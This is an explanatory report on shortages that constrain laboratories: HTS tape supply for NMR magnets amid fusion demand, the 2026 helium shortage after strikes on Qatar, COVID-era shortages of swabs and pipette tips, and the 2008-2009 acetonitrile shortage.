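If tape averages one dropout per kilometre, 74% of 300-metre pieces have no dropouts, but only 41% of 900-metre pieces do. If it averages one every 300 metres, the figures fall to 37% and 5%. Two factories with the same total output but different dropout rates could therefore supply very different amounts of tape for NMR.

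Many fusion magnets can tolerate dropouts because they run several tapes side by side or leave out the insulation, which lets the current take another path. *The Quality Control Landscape for HTS Tape* (2026), from the British fusion company Tokamak Energy, says that the company and Commonwealth Fusion Systems both accept tape that makers used to discard. Tokamak Energy drilled holes through a coil, and it kept working with almost no loss of performance.

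Faraday's standard product follows fusion specifications. Pieces are longer than 300 metres and may contain some dropouts, which lets the factory sell nearly everything it makes. Advertised lengths vary widely among makers, according to the comparison in Shanghai Superconductor's prospectus.

| Maker | Length of a single piece (m) | Yearly output of 12 mm tape |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Superconductor (China) | 100–1,000 | Over 1,000 km |
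| Faraday Factory Japan | Under 400 | Over 1,000 km |
| SuperPower (US) | 200–900 | Tens to hundreds of km |
| Fujikura (Japan) | 100–600 | Tens to hundreds of km |
| Eastern Superconductor (China) | 200–500 | Tens to hundreds of km |
| SuNAM (South Korea) | 100–150 | Tens to hundreds of km |

Only two of these six offer pieces of 900 metres, and the ranges don't show how much of their tape is that long. The tape must also be even in thickness, because a lump in the copper leaves gaps in the coil.

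Testing is also difficult because makers usually measure tape in liquid nitrogen at 77 degrees above absolute zero, whereas NMR magnets run at 2 to 4 degrees. For a magnet that MagLab built with tape from 2012–2014, the best tape carried 1.8 times as much current as the worst when tested in liquid nitrogen, but 3.6 times as much at 4.2 degrees. Bird says the first measurement can't predict the second, although tapes now seem to vary less. Equipment for testing in strong fields often costs well over $1 million, and some makers have only occasional access to it. Bruker repeats the key measurement itself at 4.2 degrees.

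### Does fusion help instrument makers or crowd them out?

Instrument makers buy too little tape to have paid for these factories. If a top-field NMR magnet takes 10 km of 4 mm tape and Bruker builds ten a year, it would use the equivalent of about 33 km of 12 mm tape annually, less than 1% of world capacity. Samoilenkov estimated in 2025 that fusion used more than 70% of production.

A large customer has made a superconductor cheaper for everyone before. In the 1970s the builders of the Tevatron, an American particle accelerator, ordered more than half of the niobium-titanium wire the world was then buying, and its designers required every supplier to use the same alloy. That alloy became the standard, and the makers of hospital scanners benefited from the improved wire. Tokamak Energy doubts that the same will happen with REBCO, because the process is much more complex and no single customer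 is big enough to impose a formula.

Fusion can also take up production that others need. By July 2024 Faraday had sold most of that year's capacity and was accepting new orders only for tens of kilometres. In a sales presentation, it told customers that potential demand for 2025 and 2026 was over three times its capacity and that they might have to wait, though it had an interest in making them hurry. Tens of kilometres would still be enough for several NMR magnets, if the assumption above is about right.

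Quality is the harder problem for instrument makers. A company that buys less than 1% of the tape has little influence over what a factory makes, and it may have to pay more for extra processing. The National Academies concluded that private fusion investment would not meet the needs of other high-field magnets. Tape makers also keep changing their products to carry more current, so customers have to repeat expensive tests with each large purchase.

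Some of the changes suit both groups. In a 2024 talk, Faraday Factory Japan listed fewer dropouts and continuous pieces of more than 500 metres among its next aims. It has since introduced a tape for magnets of 40 T and above. It also makes a fusion tape and has delivered more than 8,000 km of it. MagLab plans to order tape for a 40 T magnet once it receives construction funding, which it expects in 2027.

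So far, fusion has probably helped NMR more than it has hurt it. Bruker's deliveries of its highest-field magnets sped up while the fusion companies were buying heavily, although Bruker may have bought the tape for those magnets years earlier. The danger now is that fusion orders will fall. A few large projects account for most of the demand, and in the first half of 2025 a single customer, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, provided 64% of Shanghai Superconductor's revenue. If those projects stalled, some tape makers might close, because NMR alone would buy too little tape to keep them open.

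## Why does helium keep running short, and can laboratories use less?

Only liquid helium is cold enough for the superconducting coils in NMR magnets. Most helium comes from natural-gas plants, whose owners decide how much gas to process with little regard to helium. In March 2026 war stopped production at the plant in Qatar that makes a third of the world's supply, and most of that helium still isn't reaching customers. Some laboratories have cut their helium purchases by 85% or more, but mainly with equipment they installed before the shortage.

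### From the gas field to the magnet

Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay. It drifts upwards until a layer of dense rock traps it, often with natural gas. A plant makes liquefied natural gas (LNG) by chilling natural gas to about −162 °C. The methane turns to liquid, but the helium stays a gas and is easy to draw off. An LNG plant can therefore collect helium profitably even when helium makes up well under 0.1% of the natural gas.

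Further processing removes nitrogen and other impurities. In *Helium and Rare Gases*, the US Geological Survey's latest yearly estimates, Goodin (2026) counts nine American plants that make crude helium, which is 60–80% pure. Other plants purify it to 99.997% or better. For long journeys, producers then cool the helium to −269 °C, which turns it into a liquid that takes up far less space.

The liquid travels in heavily insulated containers, but some heat always leaks in and evaporates helium, raising the pressure until a valve has to release gas. The Oregon Group, a research site for investors, says the containers hold helium for 35–48 days before this happens. A distributor such as Linde or Messer transfers the liquid to smaller insulated flasks, called dewars, and delivers them to laboratories, where staff top up their magnets.

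Each step adds to the price. Goodin puts the 2025 base price at about $12 per cubic metre of gas, before surcharges and transport. A litre of liquid helium makes about 0.74 cubic metres of gas, so it was worth around $9 at that price. Northwestern University was paying more than $31.70 a litre this spring, according to Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026).

### Why a higher price barely raises output

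By-product supply depends on demand for something else made in the same process. Helium, which is extracted from natural gas, is one example, and the solvent acetonitrile is another. Suppose the gas in a field contains 0.05% helium and sells for $300 per thousand cubic metres. That volume contains half a cubic metre of helium, worth $6 at the base price. If the price of helium doubles, the company's revenue rises from $306 to $312, or 2%. No company would drill more gas wells for a 2% increase, and if a company stops making liquefied natural gas for any reason, its helium production stops too.

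Over several years, a high price does help increase the supply of helium. It encourages gas companies to add recovery equipment to plants that now waste helium, and it encourages drilling for deposits that contain helium but little natural gas.

Two countries make three-quarters of the world's helium, by Goodin's figures.

| Country | Output in 2025 (million cubic metres) | Share of world output |
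|---|---|---|
| United States | 81 | 43% |
| Qatar | 63 | 33% |
| Russia | 18 | 9% |
| Algeria | 11 | 6% |
| Canada | 6 | 3% |
| China | 3 | 2% |
| Poland | 3 | 2% |
| World (rounded) | 190 | |

The American figure includes some helium that comes out of the ground in Canada and goes to the United States for purification.

Helium has so few producers that a fault at one large plant can cause a worldwide shortage. R&D World counts four shortages between 2006 and 2025 and attributes them to combinations of plant outages and jumps in demand. Prices reached record levels during the fourth, yet world output rose only slightly, from 157 million cubic metres in 2019 to 159 million in 2022, according to Geological Survey data reproduced by IndexMundi.

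The US federal government used to keep a buffer against shortages by storing helium underground in Texas as a gas, which keeps much longer than the liquid. Congress ordered the system's sale in 2013, and Messer completed the purchase in 2024. The sale didn't include the unit that purifies the stored helium, which belonged to another company, and the unit's lease ran out in August 2024. According to USGS's *Helium* (2025), a court let the new owner keep running the unit while the two sides negotiated. Private companies still store helium in Texas, and one opened a new cavern at Beaumont in 2025, but the government has no stockpile of its own.

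### The 2026 shortage

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February. R&D World dates the first strikes on Ras Laffan, Qatar's gas complex, to the same month. Fortune (2026), writing within three weeks of the events, reports that Qatar's state gas company stopped making LNG and helium on 2 March because of Iranian drone attacks. Two days later it declared force majeure, which releases a supplier from its contracts when events beyond its control prevent delivery. More strikes on 18 and 19 March did damage that will take years to repair.

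Few ships could leave the Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, so helium that Qatar had already liquefied was stuck as well. About 200 containers were stranded near the Gulf. A standard container holds around 40,000 litres, so if all 200 were full, they held about 6 million cubic metres of gas, or five weeks of Qatari output. Much of the helium will have boiled off by May.

Losing the containers also mattered, because each one has to return before it can carry another load. Qatar's yearly output fills about 2,100 containers, or nearly six a day. If a round trip takes 80 days, moving that output requires a fleet of about 470 by Little's law, and losing 200 would remove more than 40% of it.

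Reports of the price rise differ, partly because helium isn't traded on a public exchange. NPR (2026) reported increases of up to 50% by mid-March. Reuters reported that spot prices, which buyers without a contract pay, doubled within two weeks of the shutdown.

Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026) reported in April that distributors were telling some customers to expect only half their normal supply. Russia limited exports that month to protect its own users. The European Union and the United States had already banned Russian helium, so the limits affected their laboratories only indirectly, by increasing competition for helium from other countries.

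Qatar seemed close to restoring LNG production in June. Zawya's *QatarEnergy ready to restart LNG output, reach current capacity in one month* cited a source who said the undamaged part of the plant was ready to run. CNN's *Qatar to resume normal LNG production "within a few weeks"* (2026) reported that the country's prime minister expected normal production within that time. Buyers were less confident, and DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reported that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, would raise its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July.

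China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July, according to Gaulin's *How Lab Managers Can Respond to Helium Shortage 5.0*. China makes less than 2% of the world's helium, so the ban probably unsettled buyers more than it reduced supply. By August few ships were getting through the strait, and an analyst interviewed for Krugel's *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (2026) said Qatar was unlikely to restart fully until it trusted the route.

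By mid-October spot prices had tripled, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* (2026). On 23 October the US government designated helium a critical material, citing its importance for making chips and growing risks to supply. The Department of Energy also said in its announcement, *Energy Department Designates Helium as Critical Material to Strengthen American Manufacturing* (2026), that world demand was growing faster than production. The designation makes more federal financing available to producers, but it doesn't increase supply in the short run. In November about 30% of world supply was still cut off, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

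The March strikes damaged two production lines that made about 17% of Qatar's LNG. The widely repeated repair estimate of three to five years applies only to those lines. Their loss cuts Qatar's yearly helium exports by 14%, which is roughly 9 million cubic metres, or 5% of world output. The other 54 million cubic metres depend mainly on whether ships can use the Strait of Hormuz.

The repair estimate has also improved. On 5 December Qatar's energy minister, Saad al-Kaabi, said repairs would take closer to three years, with production returning between mid and late 2029 (Varghese, 2026, in *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*). *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (Cabral, 2026) gives mid-2029, the early end of that range. Lifting the rest of the force majeure depends on the strait, and al-Kaabi didn't give a date for it.

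### Who gets the helium that is left?

Distributors ration helium by type of customer as well as by price. Phil Kornbluth, a helium market consultant, told Physics Today that hospital imaging departments and chip makers come first. Researchers rank lower, along with sellers of party balloons.

This ranking makes a shortage much worse for customers at the bottom. Suppose supply falls by 30%, from 100 units to 70, and priority customers still get their usual 50. The other customers then share 20 units instead of 50, a cut of 60%. Research accounts for only about 10% of world helium use, so stopping all of it would cover just a third of this shortfall.

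AI is increasing competition for helium. Chip manufacturing overtook medical imaging as the largest use of helium by 2025, according to Kornbluth's figures, and AI is a large part of the reason chip factories are expanding. Chip makers have had supply problems too. One of Polar Semiconductor's three suppliers restricted deliveries to the Minnesota company. But Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St Louis, told Marketplace in November that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant.

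American laboratories ran short even though the United States exports far more helium than it imports, and Goodin's figures suggest that Qatar normally supplies only about 4% of what the country uses. The big distributors buy and sell in many countries, so a loss in one place reduces what they can deliver elsewhere. A laboratory's choice of distributor therefore mattered a great deal. Northwestern's supplier, Messer, raised its price by about 14% early in the war. The University of Connecticut's health centre had to pay twice as much to another source after its supplier, which relied on Qatari helium, declared force majeure.

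### What laboratories did

Recycling, stocks or long-term contracts protected many laboratories at first, according to researchers and facility managers who spoke to Physics Today in April. The physics department at the University of Illinois had taken a helium delivery in February, just before the war. Stuart Brown, who chairs physics and astronomy at UCLA, said his department was buying a small fraction of what it would have bought five or ten years earlier.

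Others were already in difficulty. Hayes was hearing of allotments cut in half. Linde completely stopped supplying liquid helium to Massachusetts General Hospital's Martinos Center in Boston, and the centre expected to shut down a magnet for imaging rodents if it couldn't find more.

There seems to be no public count of the magnets that laboratories have shut down. The clearest report comes from Japan, where Yohei Miyanoiri of the University of Osaka said that facilities without their own liquefiers increasingly had to turn off instruments. Their users moved to shared centres such as his. Sharing instruments makes better use of the helium, because magnets boil it off even when idle.

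Turning a magnet off saves little helium unless it stays off for a long time, because the coil warms up and cooling it again takes a lot of liquid helium. The Connecticut centre needed about 2,000 litres to cool a second-hand NMR magnet. If a magnet of that size normally boils off 500 litres a year, a laboratory would have to leave it off for more than four years to save any helium.

Hayes also described how researchers rescued each other's magnets in earlier shortages. Some left a dewar on a loading dock for a colleague across town to collect. Others bought helium gas from a welder and had it liquefied.

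### Recycling helium

A recovery system collects the gas that boils off, removes air and moisture, and turns it back into liquid. ETH Zurich's system recovers about 85% of the helium used across the laboratories it serves, and more than 90% for one group of NMR instruments, according to Gaulin. The effect on purchases is:

helium bought = helium used × (1 − share recovered)

At 85% recovery, a laboratory buys 15% of the helium it uses, so the same purchases can support almost seven times as many instruments as they could without recovery. Raising recovery to 90% cuts those purchases by a third.

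Whether recovering helium pays depends mostly on how much a laboratory uses. Suppose a system costs $400,000 to install and $40,000 a year to run. A department that uses 10,000 litres a year would save 8,500 litres, worth about $270,000 at Northwestern's price, and would earn back the installation cost in less than two years. A group that uses 500 litres would save about $13,500 a year, which is less than the running costs. Small users can do better by sharing a system, if they are close enough to pipe or carry the gas to it. Olaris, a company that uses NMR to monitor kidney transplants, hasn't installed a system because of the up-front cost and the space it would need.

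Recovery systems also often can't capture the helium released when a magnet quenches, because it boils off too quickly. The Technical University of Munich lost helium from a 22.3-tesla magnet this way in February 2024.

### Buying less thirsty equipment

Newer magnets, such as Bruker's compact 1.0 GHz model, lose much less helium than older ones. But high-field magnets cost far more than the helium they use, so a laboratory will rarely replace one just to save helium. A new magnet also needs a first fill of helium, and 2,000 litres would cost about $63,000 at Northwestern's price.

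Closed-cycle coolers can remove the need for regular helium deliveries. They work like a refrigerator, compressing and expanding the same helium gas in a sealed loop. Some cool the equipment directly, while others turn the helium that boils off a magnet back into liquid on site.

These coolers use a lot of electricity. One that draws 10 kilowatts all year uses about 88,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $13,000 at 15 cents each. The same money would buy more than 400 litres of helium at Northwestern's price. If a magnet loses less than that in a year, the cooler costs more to run than the helium it saves, though a laboratory might still want one in case of a shortage. Vibration is a bigger obstacle for some experiments. Physics Today reports that it interferes with high-field NMR and with scanning tunnelling microscopes, which can image single atoms. The coolers are also too heavy for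 balloon-borne telescopes.

### Other gases for chromatography

Gas chromatographs are easier to change because they use helium only to carry the sample through the column. Hydrogen can do this faster than helium, often with sharper results. Nitrogen is cheap and safe, but it is slower and separates similar substances less well. Gaulin advises against using nitrogen for most mass spectrometry of substances at low concentrations.

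Hydrogen or nitrogen can replace all the helium that carries the sample through a gas chromatograph, and both gases cost little. Most of the expense is in adapting the instrument and proving that it still works. A laboratory may need new tubing, filters and columns, and must recheck every method because the substances may emerge at different times or in a different order. Laboratories that do regulated testing must also repeat their validation. Hydrogen is flammable, so the room needs ventilation and leak detection. Many suppliers recommend a generator that makes small amounts of hydrogen as needed, which avoids storing cylinders.

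Laboratories that can't switch from helium to another carrier gas can fit their gas chromatographs with devices that supply nitrogen while the instrument is idle. If a chromatograph runs for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, this could save up to about three-quarters of its helium. An autonomous laboratory that runs the same instrument almost continuously would save very little.

### Where could new helium come from?

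American producers are adding plants, but so far these haven't raised output much. Goodin lists six operations that started in 2025, in New Mexico, Colorado, Kansas and Montana. Yet national output rose only from 80 to 81 million cubic metres, perhaps because the new sites are small or older fields are declining. The Energy Department says existing extraction plants are at their limits and new ones take years to permit and build (McDermott and St. John, 2026, *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*).

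Larger projects are at an early stage. Blue Spruce Operating plans a helium and natural gas plant in Wyoming, and start-ups are exploring in Minnesota and the Southwest. Kornbluth said their biggest hurdle is raising money, since they have no income yet (Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026)). The United States would have to increase its output by 78% to replace everything Qatar made in 2025, or by about 11% to replace only what the damaged trains made. The smaller increase is more realistic by the end of the decade.

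Canada's potential may be smaller than its industry's supporters suggest. Krugel reports that the country has a fifth of the world's helium reserves, but Goodin's figures give it about 5% of identified resources, a broader category. Still, western Canada's helium lies in pockets of nitrogen, away from natural gas, so companies can drill for it whenever the helium price justifies it. Canada has no plant to liquefy helium and sends its helium to the United States by truck. North American Helium wants to build a liquefier in Saskatchewan, but exporters would also need more containers and better rail and port connections. The Canadian explorer Avanti has left its Alberta land dormant and is developing a field in Montana, where it can start faster.

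South Africa also has a new plant, but it made less than half a million cubic metres in 2025. Qatar expects to start the first LNG train of a large expansion in the first half of 2027. Any helium from that project would have to leave through the same strait.

Reopening the strait would therefore help sooner than any new plant. In October Kornbluth said reopening it would probably end the shortage at once. In April he had estimated that production would take months to recover, which seems a safer estimate because Qatar also has to get its containers back, fill them and ship them. Either way, a helium company that raises money now and starts production in 2029 may find that Qatar is already back in the market.

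## What happened to reagents and plastic supplies when demand jumped in 2020?

Laboratory supplies ran short in 2020 because COVID-19 testing multiplied demand worldwide within weeks, whereas the 2026 helium shortage began with a loss of supply. Makers of swabs and sample tubes raised their output many times over within about a year, but pipette tips, the disposable plastic cones used to move small amounts of liquid, were still scarce in 2021.

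### What one test uses up

A PCR test detects a virus by copying its genetic material until there is enough to measure. A nurse collects the sample on a sterile swab and puts it in a tube of transport liquid, which preserves the virus on the way to the laboratory. There, an extraction kit separates the virus's RNA from the rest of the sample. Enzymes turn the RNA into DNA and copy it, roughly doubling the amount in each cycle of heating and cooling. Short pieces of DNA called primers mark the stretch to copy, and probes glow as the copies build up.

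The reactions take place in a plastic plate, and each transfer of liquid needs a clean tip, often with a filter that keeps droplets out of the pipette. A test uses four tips on average, according to a distributor interviewed for *The U.S. Faces Another Pandemic Shortage, This Time For Lab Equipment* (Herships, 2021).

A laboratory that lacks any one of these items can't run the test. Most of the reagents and components for laboratory-designed tests ran short at some point, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 Testing Supply Chain*. *Testing & Diagnostics*, from the US health department's preparedness agency (ASPR), says early shortages of a few items, such as swabs and reagents, gave way to wider shortages of tips and other parts as resin ran short.

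### Swabs, tubes and extraction kits

Several makers published figures for their own output or capacity. The table converts them to monthly amounts.

| Product | Maker | Earlier (per month) | Later (per month) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swabs | Puritan (US) | About 5 million | Over 140 million by 2021 | 30 times |
| Flocked swabs | COPAN (Italy) | 22 million | 83 million by 2021 | 4 times |
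| Tubes of transport liquid | Thermo Fisher, Lenexa plant (US) | 0.2 million | 35 million by about August 2020 | 160 times |
| Extraction reagents | QIAGEN (Germany) | Enough for 1.5 million tests | Enough for up to 20 million tests | 13 times |

Puritan's growth depended on a building, machines and people. With its construction partner Cianbro, the company stripped an abandoned smoke-detector factory in Maine to its steel frame and began making swabs there within eight weeks. Finishing the plant took another five months. Puritan Medical Products' *90 Million Swabs a Month* (2020) gives 18 to 20 months as the normal time for such a project. The Department of Defense had promised extra swabs from May in *DOD Details $75 Million Defense Production Act Title 3 Puritan Contract*, but the plant didn't start until 6 July.

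The machines that wrap each swab normally take about a year to build. Puritan sent one, with its design plans, to Bath Iron Works, a naval shipyard, which took it apart and built 30 more in two months, with more than 300 employees on the work. Mainebiz's *Factories to meet pandemic needs* reports that raw materials were easy to get but workers were hard to find. Puritan grew from about 500 employees to 1,300, and some new hires never came back.

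The 30-fold increase in Puritan's swab output reported by Mainebiz may be overstated. It implies that the company made about 5 million swabs a month before the pandemic, but Puritan was already making 20 million a month before the new plant opened. Either the old factory had quadrupled its output that spring or the two figures count different swabs. Measured from 20 million a month, output rose sevenfold.

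Early in the pandemic, COPAN could make just over 5 million flocked swabs a week. It made room at its Italian headquarters by moving the assembly of its laboratory robots to another site. It also hired 300 people and ran the factory day and night, according to COPAN (2021). In 2021 it announced that it had reached a billion swabs a year.

Transport liquid is easy to mix, but the maker has to fill the tubes in sterile conditions. Thermo Fisher's existing site in Lenexa, Kansas, went from 50,000 tubes a week to more than a million by mid-May, according to Thermo Fisher Scientific (2020). The company then built a $40 million plant there in six weeks. This carried little financial risk because the company held a $381 million government contract, as CHEManager's *Thermo Fisher Adds Plant for Viral Transport Media* (2020) reports. Area Development's *Thermo Fisher Scientific Opens $40 Million Production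 Center in Lenexa, Kansas* puts output after the opening at more than 8 million tubes a week. The 160-fold rise is so large partly because the site started at only 50,000 tubes a week, while COPAN could already make 1.2 million a week early in the pandemic.

QIAGEN's extraction kits contain moulded plastic parts as well as chemicals. QIAGEN planned to increase its monthly capacity from enough kits for 1.5 million tests to enough for 6.5 million by the end of April 2020, and QIAGEN's *Preparing for the next pandemic* says capacity later reached 20 million. This required Nolato Treff, a Swiss plastics firm, to expand too. Nolato had trouble getting face masks for its staff because it had to convince the mask maker that a plastics factory's order was urgent (QIAGEN's *Nolato Treff AG*).

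### Why were pipette tips slower?

World demand for pipette tips rose much less than demand for swabs. Tip demand grew from about 8 billion in 2019 to 11 billion in 2020, according to Rick Shaffer of Hekuma, a German company that builds automated tip-making equipment (Geiselman, in *Hekuma meets pandemic demand for automated equipment for pipette tips*). Shaffer forecast 17 billion for 2021 and 22 billion for 2022, but these forecasts may be optimistic because Hekuma sells the equipment.

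A tip starts as molten plastic, which a machine injects into a steel mould with many identical cavities. The most that one line can make is:

tips per year = cavities × seconds in a year / seconds per cycle

A system with 128 cavities and a cycle of 4.8 seconds would make about 840 million tips a year if it ran without stopping. Hekuma rates its largest system at 700 million a year, which allows for some stoppages. In theory, five such systems could have made all 3 billion extra tips in 2020.

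Pipette tips aren't interchangeable. They come in many sizes, and laboratory robots often need their own design. Many of these designs are proprietary and only a handful of companies make them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pipette Tip Supply Gaps Snarl Cash Infusion for Covid-19 Testing* (2021). Each design needs its own mould, so a company that makes many designs can't just buy one large production line. Hekuma's smallest system, with 16 cavities, makes 70 million tips a year, and meeting the 2020 increase would have taken 43 of these systems.

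Each line is also hard to build. Plastics Technology describes cycles of under six seconds, during which a robot has to empty a mould of 32 or 64 cavities. Cameras then check every tip's dimensions so that bad ones can be rejected, and on many lines another machine inserts the filters. Tecan (2020), a Swiss maker of laboratory robots and their tips, calls the equipment "highly specialized". A shipyard could copy Puritan's wrapping machine from a working example, but a new tip line needs precise moulds and has to pass quality checks before any tips can ship.

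Demand shifted towards filtered tips at the same time. Before the pandemic, about 35% of tips had filters, or 2.8 billion a year by Shaffer's figures. He expected most tips to have filters in 2022, which would mean at least 11 billion. Demand for filtered tips, which laboratories needed most, was therefore on course to quadruple while total demand less than tripled.

Polypropylene, the main material in pipette tips, then ran short after a winter storm in February 2021 cut power to much of the Texas chemical industry. The oil company Total estimated that the storm had affected over 85% of American polypropylene capacity, according to STAT's *How blackouts, fires, and a pandemic are driving shortages of pipette tips*. Manufacturers that couldn't get the plastic couldn't increase production, even if they had added moulding lines.

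Existing factories increased production. Rainin, an American tip maker owned by Mettler-Toledo, raised its capacity by an estimated 60% in six months while working round the clock (Mettler Toledo). Tecan was drawing on its emergency stock in July 2020, according to Deccan Herald's *It's like Groundhog Day*, and had doubled its worldwide capacity by late October. Both then needed more moulds and machines to expand further.

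### What the government contracts bought

The US government paid for much of the next expansion. It relied heavily on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it put its own orders ahead of a supplier's other orders and help pay for factories. GAO's *Agencies Are Taking Steps to Improve Future Use of Defense Production Act* (2021) counts 73 priority contracts and orders for medical supplies by September 2021, and 60 projects and other actions to expand production, some under other laws. The government made at least six awards for pipette tips or the resin in them, at least one after GAO's count.

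| Company | Award | Government money | Planned addition per month | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tecan | October 2020 | $33 million | Up to 40 million tips | First output October 2021 |
| Corning | December 2020 | $15 million | 57 million tips | October 2021 |
| Thermo Fisher | August 2021 | $192.5 million | Up to 160 million tips | August 2024 |
| Rainin | September 2021 | $35.8 million | 70 million tips | January 2023 |
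| Labcon | Not given | $59.3 million | 136 million tips, 31 million tubes | October 2025 |
| Premix | May 2022 | $79.9 million | Resin for 200 million tests | September 2025 |

The five tip makers planned to add about 460 million tips a month, or 5.6 billion a year, which is more than two-thirds of what the world used in 2019. But only the Tecan and Corning lines, about a fifth of the total, were due to start before the end of 2021. Peter Kyriacopoulos of the Association of Public Health Laboratories told Bloomberg Law that March, "Money can't buy more of stuff that's not there." He had heard that new production would take nine months, but he didn't know when that period had started.

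Adding lines to an existing factory seems to have been much quicker and cheaper than building a new one. The government gave Corning ten months to expand its plant in Durham, North Carolina, and paid about 2 cents per pipette tip of yearly capacity (*DOD Awards $15 Million Firm Fixed Price Contract to Corning Incorporated*, 2020). It paid Tecan, which had no American tip production to build on, about 7 cents per tip of yearly capacity (*DOD and HHS Award $33 Million Contract to Tecan*, 2020).

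Thermo Fisher's award equals 10 cents per tip and helped pay for a new 35,000-square-metre site in Mebane, North Carolina. The Department of Defense gave the company three years, according to *DOD Announces $194.5 Million in Industrial Base Expansion Contract Awards* (2021). The plant opened after four, in August 2025, according to Thermo Fisher Scientific, long after the rush for COVID tests had ended. These costs per tip include only government money, not what the companies spent themselves.

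New sterilisation and resin capacity was due later than new moulding capacity. The Department of Defense's *DoD Awards $35.8 Million Contract to Mettler-Toledo Rainin, LLC* (2021) gave September 2023 as the planned date for a sterilisation facility, eight months after the extra moulding capacity. Premix, a Finnish-owned company, makes resin containing carbon black, which lets a pipette tip conduct electricity so that a robot can sense when the tip touches liquid. JPEO-CBRND (2022), a US military procurement office, set September 2025 as the target for Premix's new plant. ASPR's *Trump Administration Helps Open Cutting-Edge Facility to Boost Domestic Medical Supply Production* (2025) announced the plant's opening in June 2025, three months early but three years after the award.

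Companies told GAO that the Defense Production Act had helped them get materials and expand faster than they could have alone. But GAO talked to only a few firms, all of which had received contracts under the act, so they were likely to approve of it.

### Research unrelated to COVID-19

The priority orders that sped up testing delayed supplies for other buyers. Corning named these orders as one of the biggest causes of delay, according to Herships. A Pittsburgh laboratory working on rare genetic diseases asked for a quote on pipette tips in January 2021 and expected delivery in June. Its staff kept a reserve of tips. Robots that use the tips could also take months to arrive.

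Newborn screening was the most worrying case. Laboratories use 30 to 40 pipette tips to test each baby for dozens of genetic conditions, some of which need immediate treatment. In spring 2021, laboratories in 14 states had less than a month's supply, STAT reports. Newborn screening uses few tips compared with COVID testing. Screening the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year takes about 126 million tips, which a million COVID tests a day would use in about a month.

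Waits varied widely by product. A University of Pittsburgh notice listed lead times of one to two weeks for most Rainin tips, but seven weeks for one popular filtered size and eleven for its low-retention version. The university advised departments to place standing orders to "get in line".

Prices rose unevenly. One research company was paying 300% more for gloves. At OMRF, a medical research institute in Oklahoma, the cost of one routine item rose 80%, and some laboratories considered going back to glass. By contrast, a pipette tip maker added a surcharge of only 4.75% when the price of its plastic resin nearly doubled. If the surcharge covered the whole increase, resin makes up only about 5% of the price of a tip, so makers could have paid far more for resin without raising prices much, but they couldn't get enough of it.

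Few laboratories knew how suppliers decided whose order to fill. North Carolina's public health laboratory director called the process "black box magic". MilliporeSigma told STAT that it served customers on a first-come, first-served basis, while Corning declined to comment.

Most of the biotech companies that STAT interviewed had not stopped work, so the damage was mainly delay. Smithsonian magazine's *A Shortage of Plastic Pipette Tips Is Delaying Biology Research* describes a San Diego biologist who was checking the stockroom every other day and planning six to eight weeks ahead. Delay is worse for people on short contracts. The Scientist's *Supply shortages hit life science labs hard* (2021) reports that some researchers feared missing the milestones they needed to advance their careers.

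### How laboratories used less

Testing laboratories could save reagents by pooling. They mixed samples from several people, tested the mixture, and retested each person only if the mixture was positive. If each pool has n people and a share p of them are infected, then:

tests per person = 1/n + 1 − (1 − p)^n

With pools of ten and 1% of people infected, this comes to 0.2 tests per person, a saving of 80%. At 10% infected, the saving falls to 25%, and at 30%, pooling takes more tests than testing everyone separately. Pooling therefore helps least in a severe outbreak, when supplies are likely to be shortest. It saves no swabs or transport tubes, and each sample still needs a pipette tip to move it into the pool.

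Pooling also makes the test less sensitive. Mixing ten samples dilutes the virus from one infected person tenfold, and PCR needs 3.3 extra doublings to make up for that, so the test may miss people who carry very little virus.

Some laboratories skipped extraction, heating the sample and putting it straight into the PCR reaction, which saved the extraction kit and the tips used with it. But a kit also removes substances that interfere with the enzymes, and it can concentrate the RNA. Skipping a kit that concentrates the RNA fourfold makes the test a quarter as sensitive. Another option is to use home-made enzymes, which avoid these drawbacks if they are as good as bought ones. A biochemistry laboratory can produce them in bacteria, but it has to purify and check every batch, and the method saves no plastic.

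Research laboratories had fewer such options. A chemist screening thousands of compounds can pool them if most will have no effect, but most experiments need a separate result for every sample. Some laboratories washed and reused tips, which risks carrying traces of one sample into the next. Filtered tips can't be washed, so the California start-up Octant saved its supply for the most sensitive steps. Washing would be harder still for an autonomous laboratory, because its robots need straight, clean tips in the right trays. It would also be competing for robot tips, whose production was the slowest to expand.

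### Acetonitrile, 2008–2009

More money and machines eventually produced more pipette tips, but they could do little to increase the supply of acetonitrile, a solvent used in liquid chromatography. Like helium, acetonitrile is a by-product, and it comes from plants that make acrylonitrile, an ingredient of the plastics and fibres in cars and carpets.

Several events cut the supply of acetonitrile in 2008. China shut factories to clean the air for the Beijing Olympics, and Hurricane Ike stopped a major producer in Texas. Chromatography Online's *Continuing Acetonitrile Shortage* attributes the lasting problem to the recession. People bought fewer cars, so factories needed less acrylonitrile, and acetonitrile output fell with it, although laboratories wanted as much as before. In some cases prices rose as much as six to eight times (Chromatography Online's *Acetonitrile-Free Chromatographic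 Methodology*).

Even that didn't lead anyone to build a plant dedicated to acetonitrile. Jones (2009) wrote in *HPLC in a World Without Acetonitrile* that no factory made it as its main product and that there was "little prospect of one being built". Suppliers rationed what they had, and some sold only to existing customers. One supplier didn't expect normal quantities to return until late 2009 or early 2010, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *LC Firms and the Acetonitrile Shortage*.

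Laboratories had more success in using less solvent. The volume needed is proportional to the square of the column's diameter, so changing from a 4.6 mm column to a 2.1 mm one saves about 79%. Waters estimated that its newer chromatographs used at least 70% less solvent than traditional ones (Rosoman (2008), in *Faced with Global Acetonitrile Shortage, Analytical Labs Turn to ACQUITY UPLC*). Waters was selling those instruments, but its estimate is close to the saving calculated from the column diameters.

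### A warehouse problem in 2026

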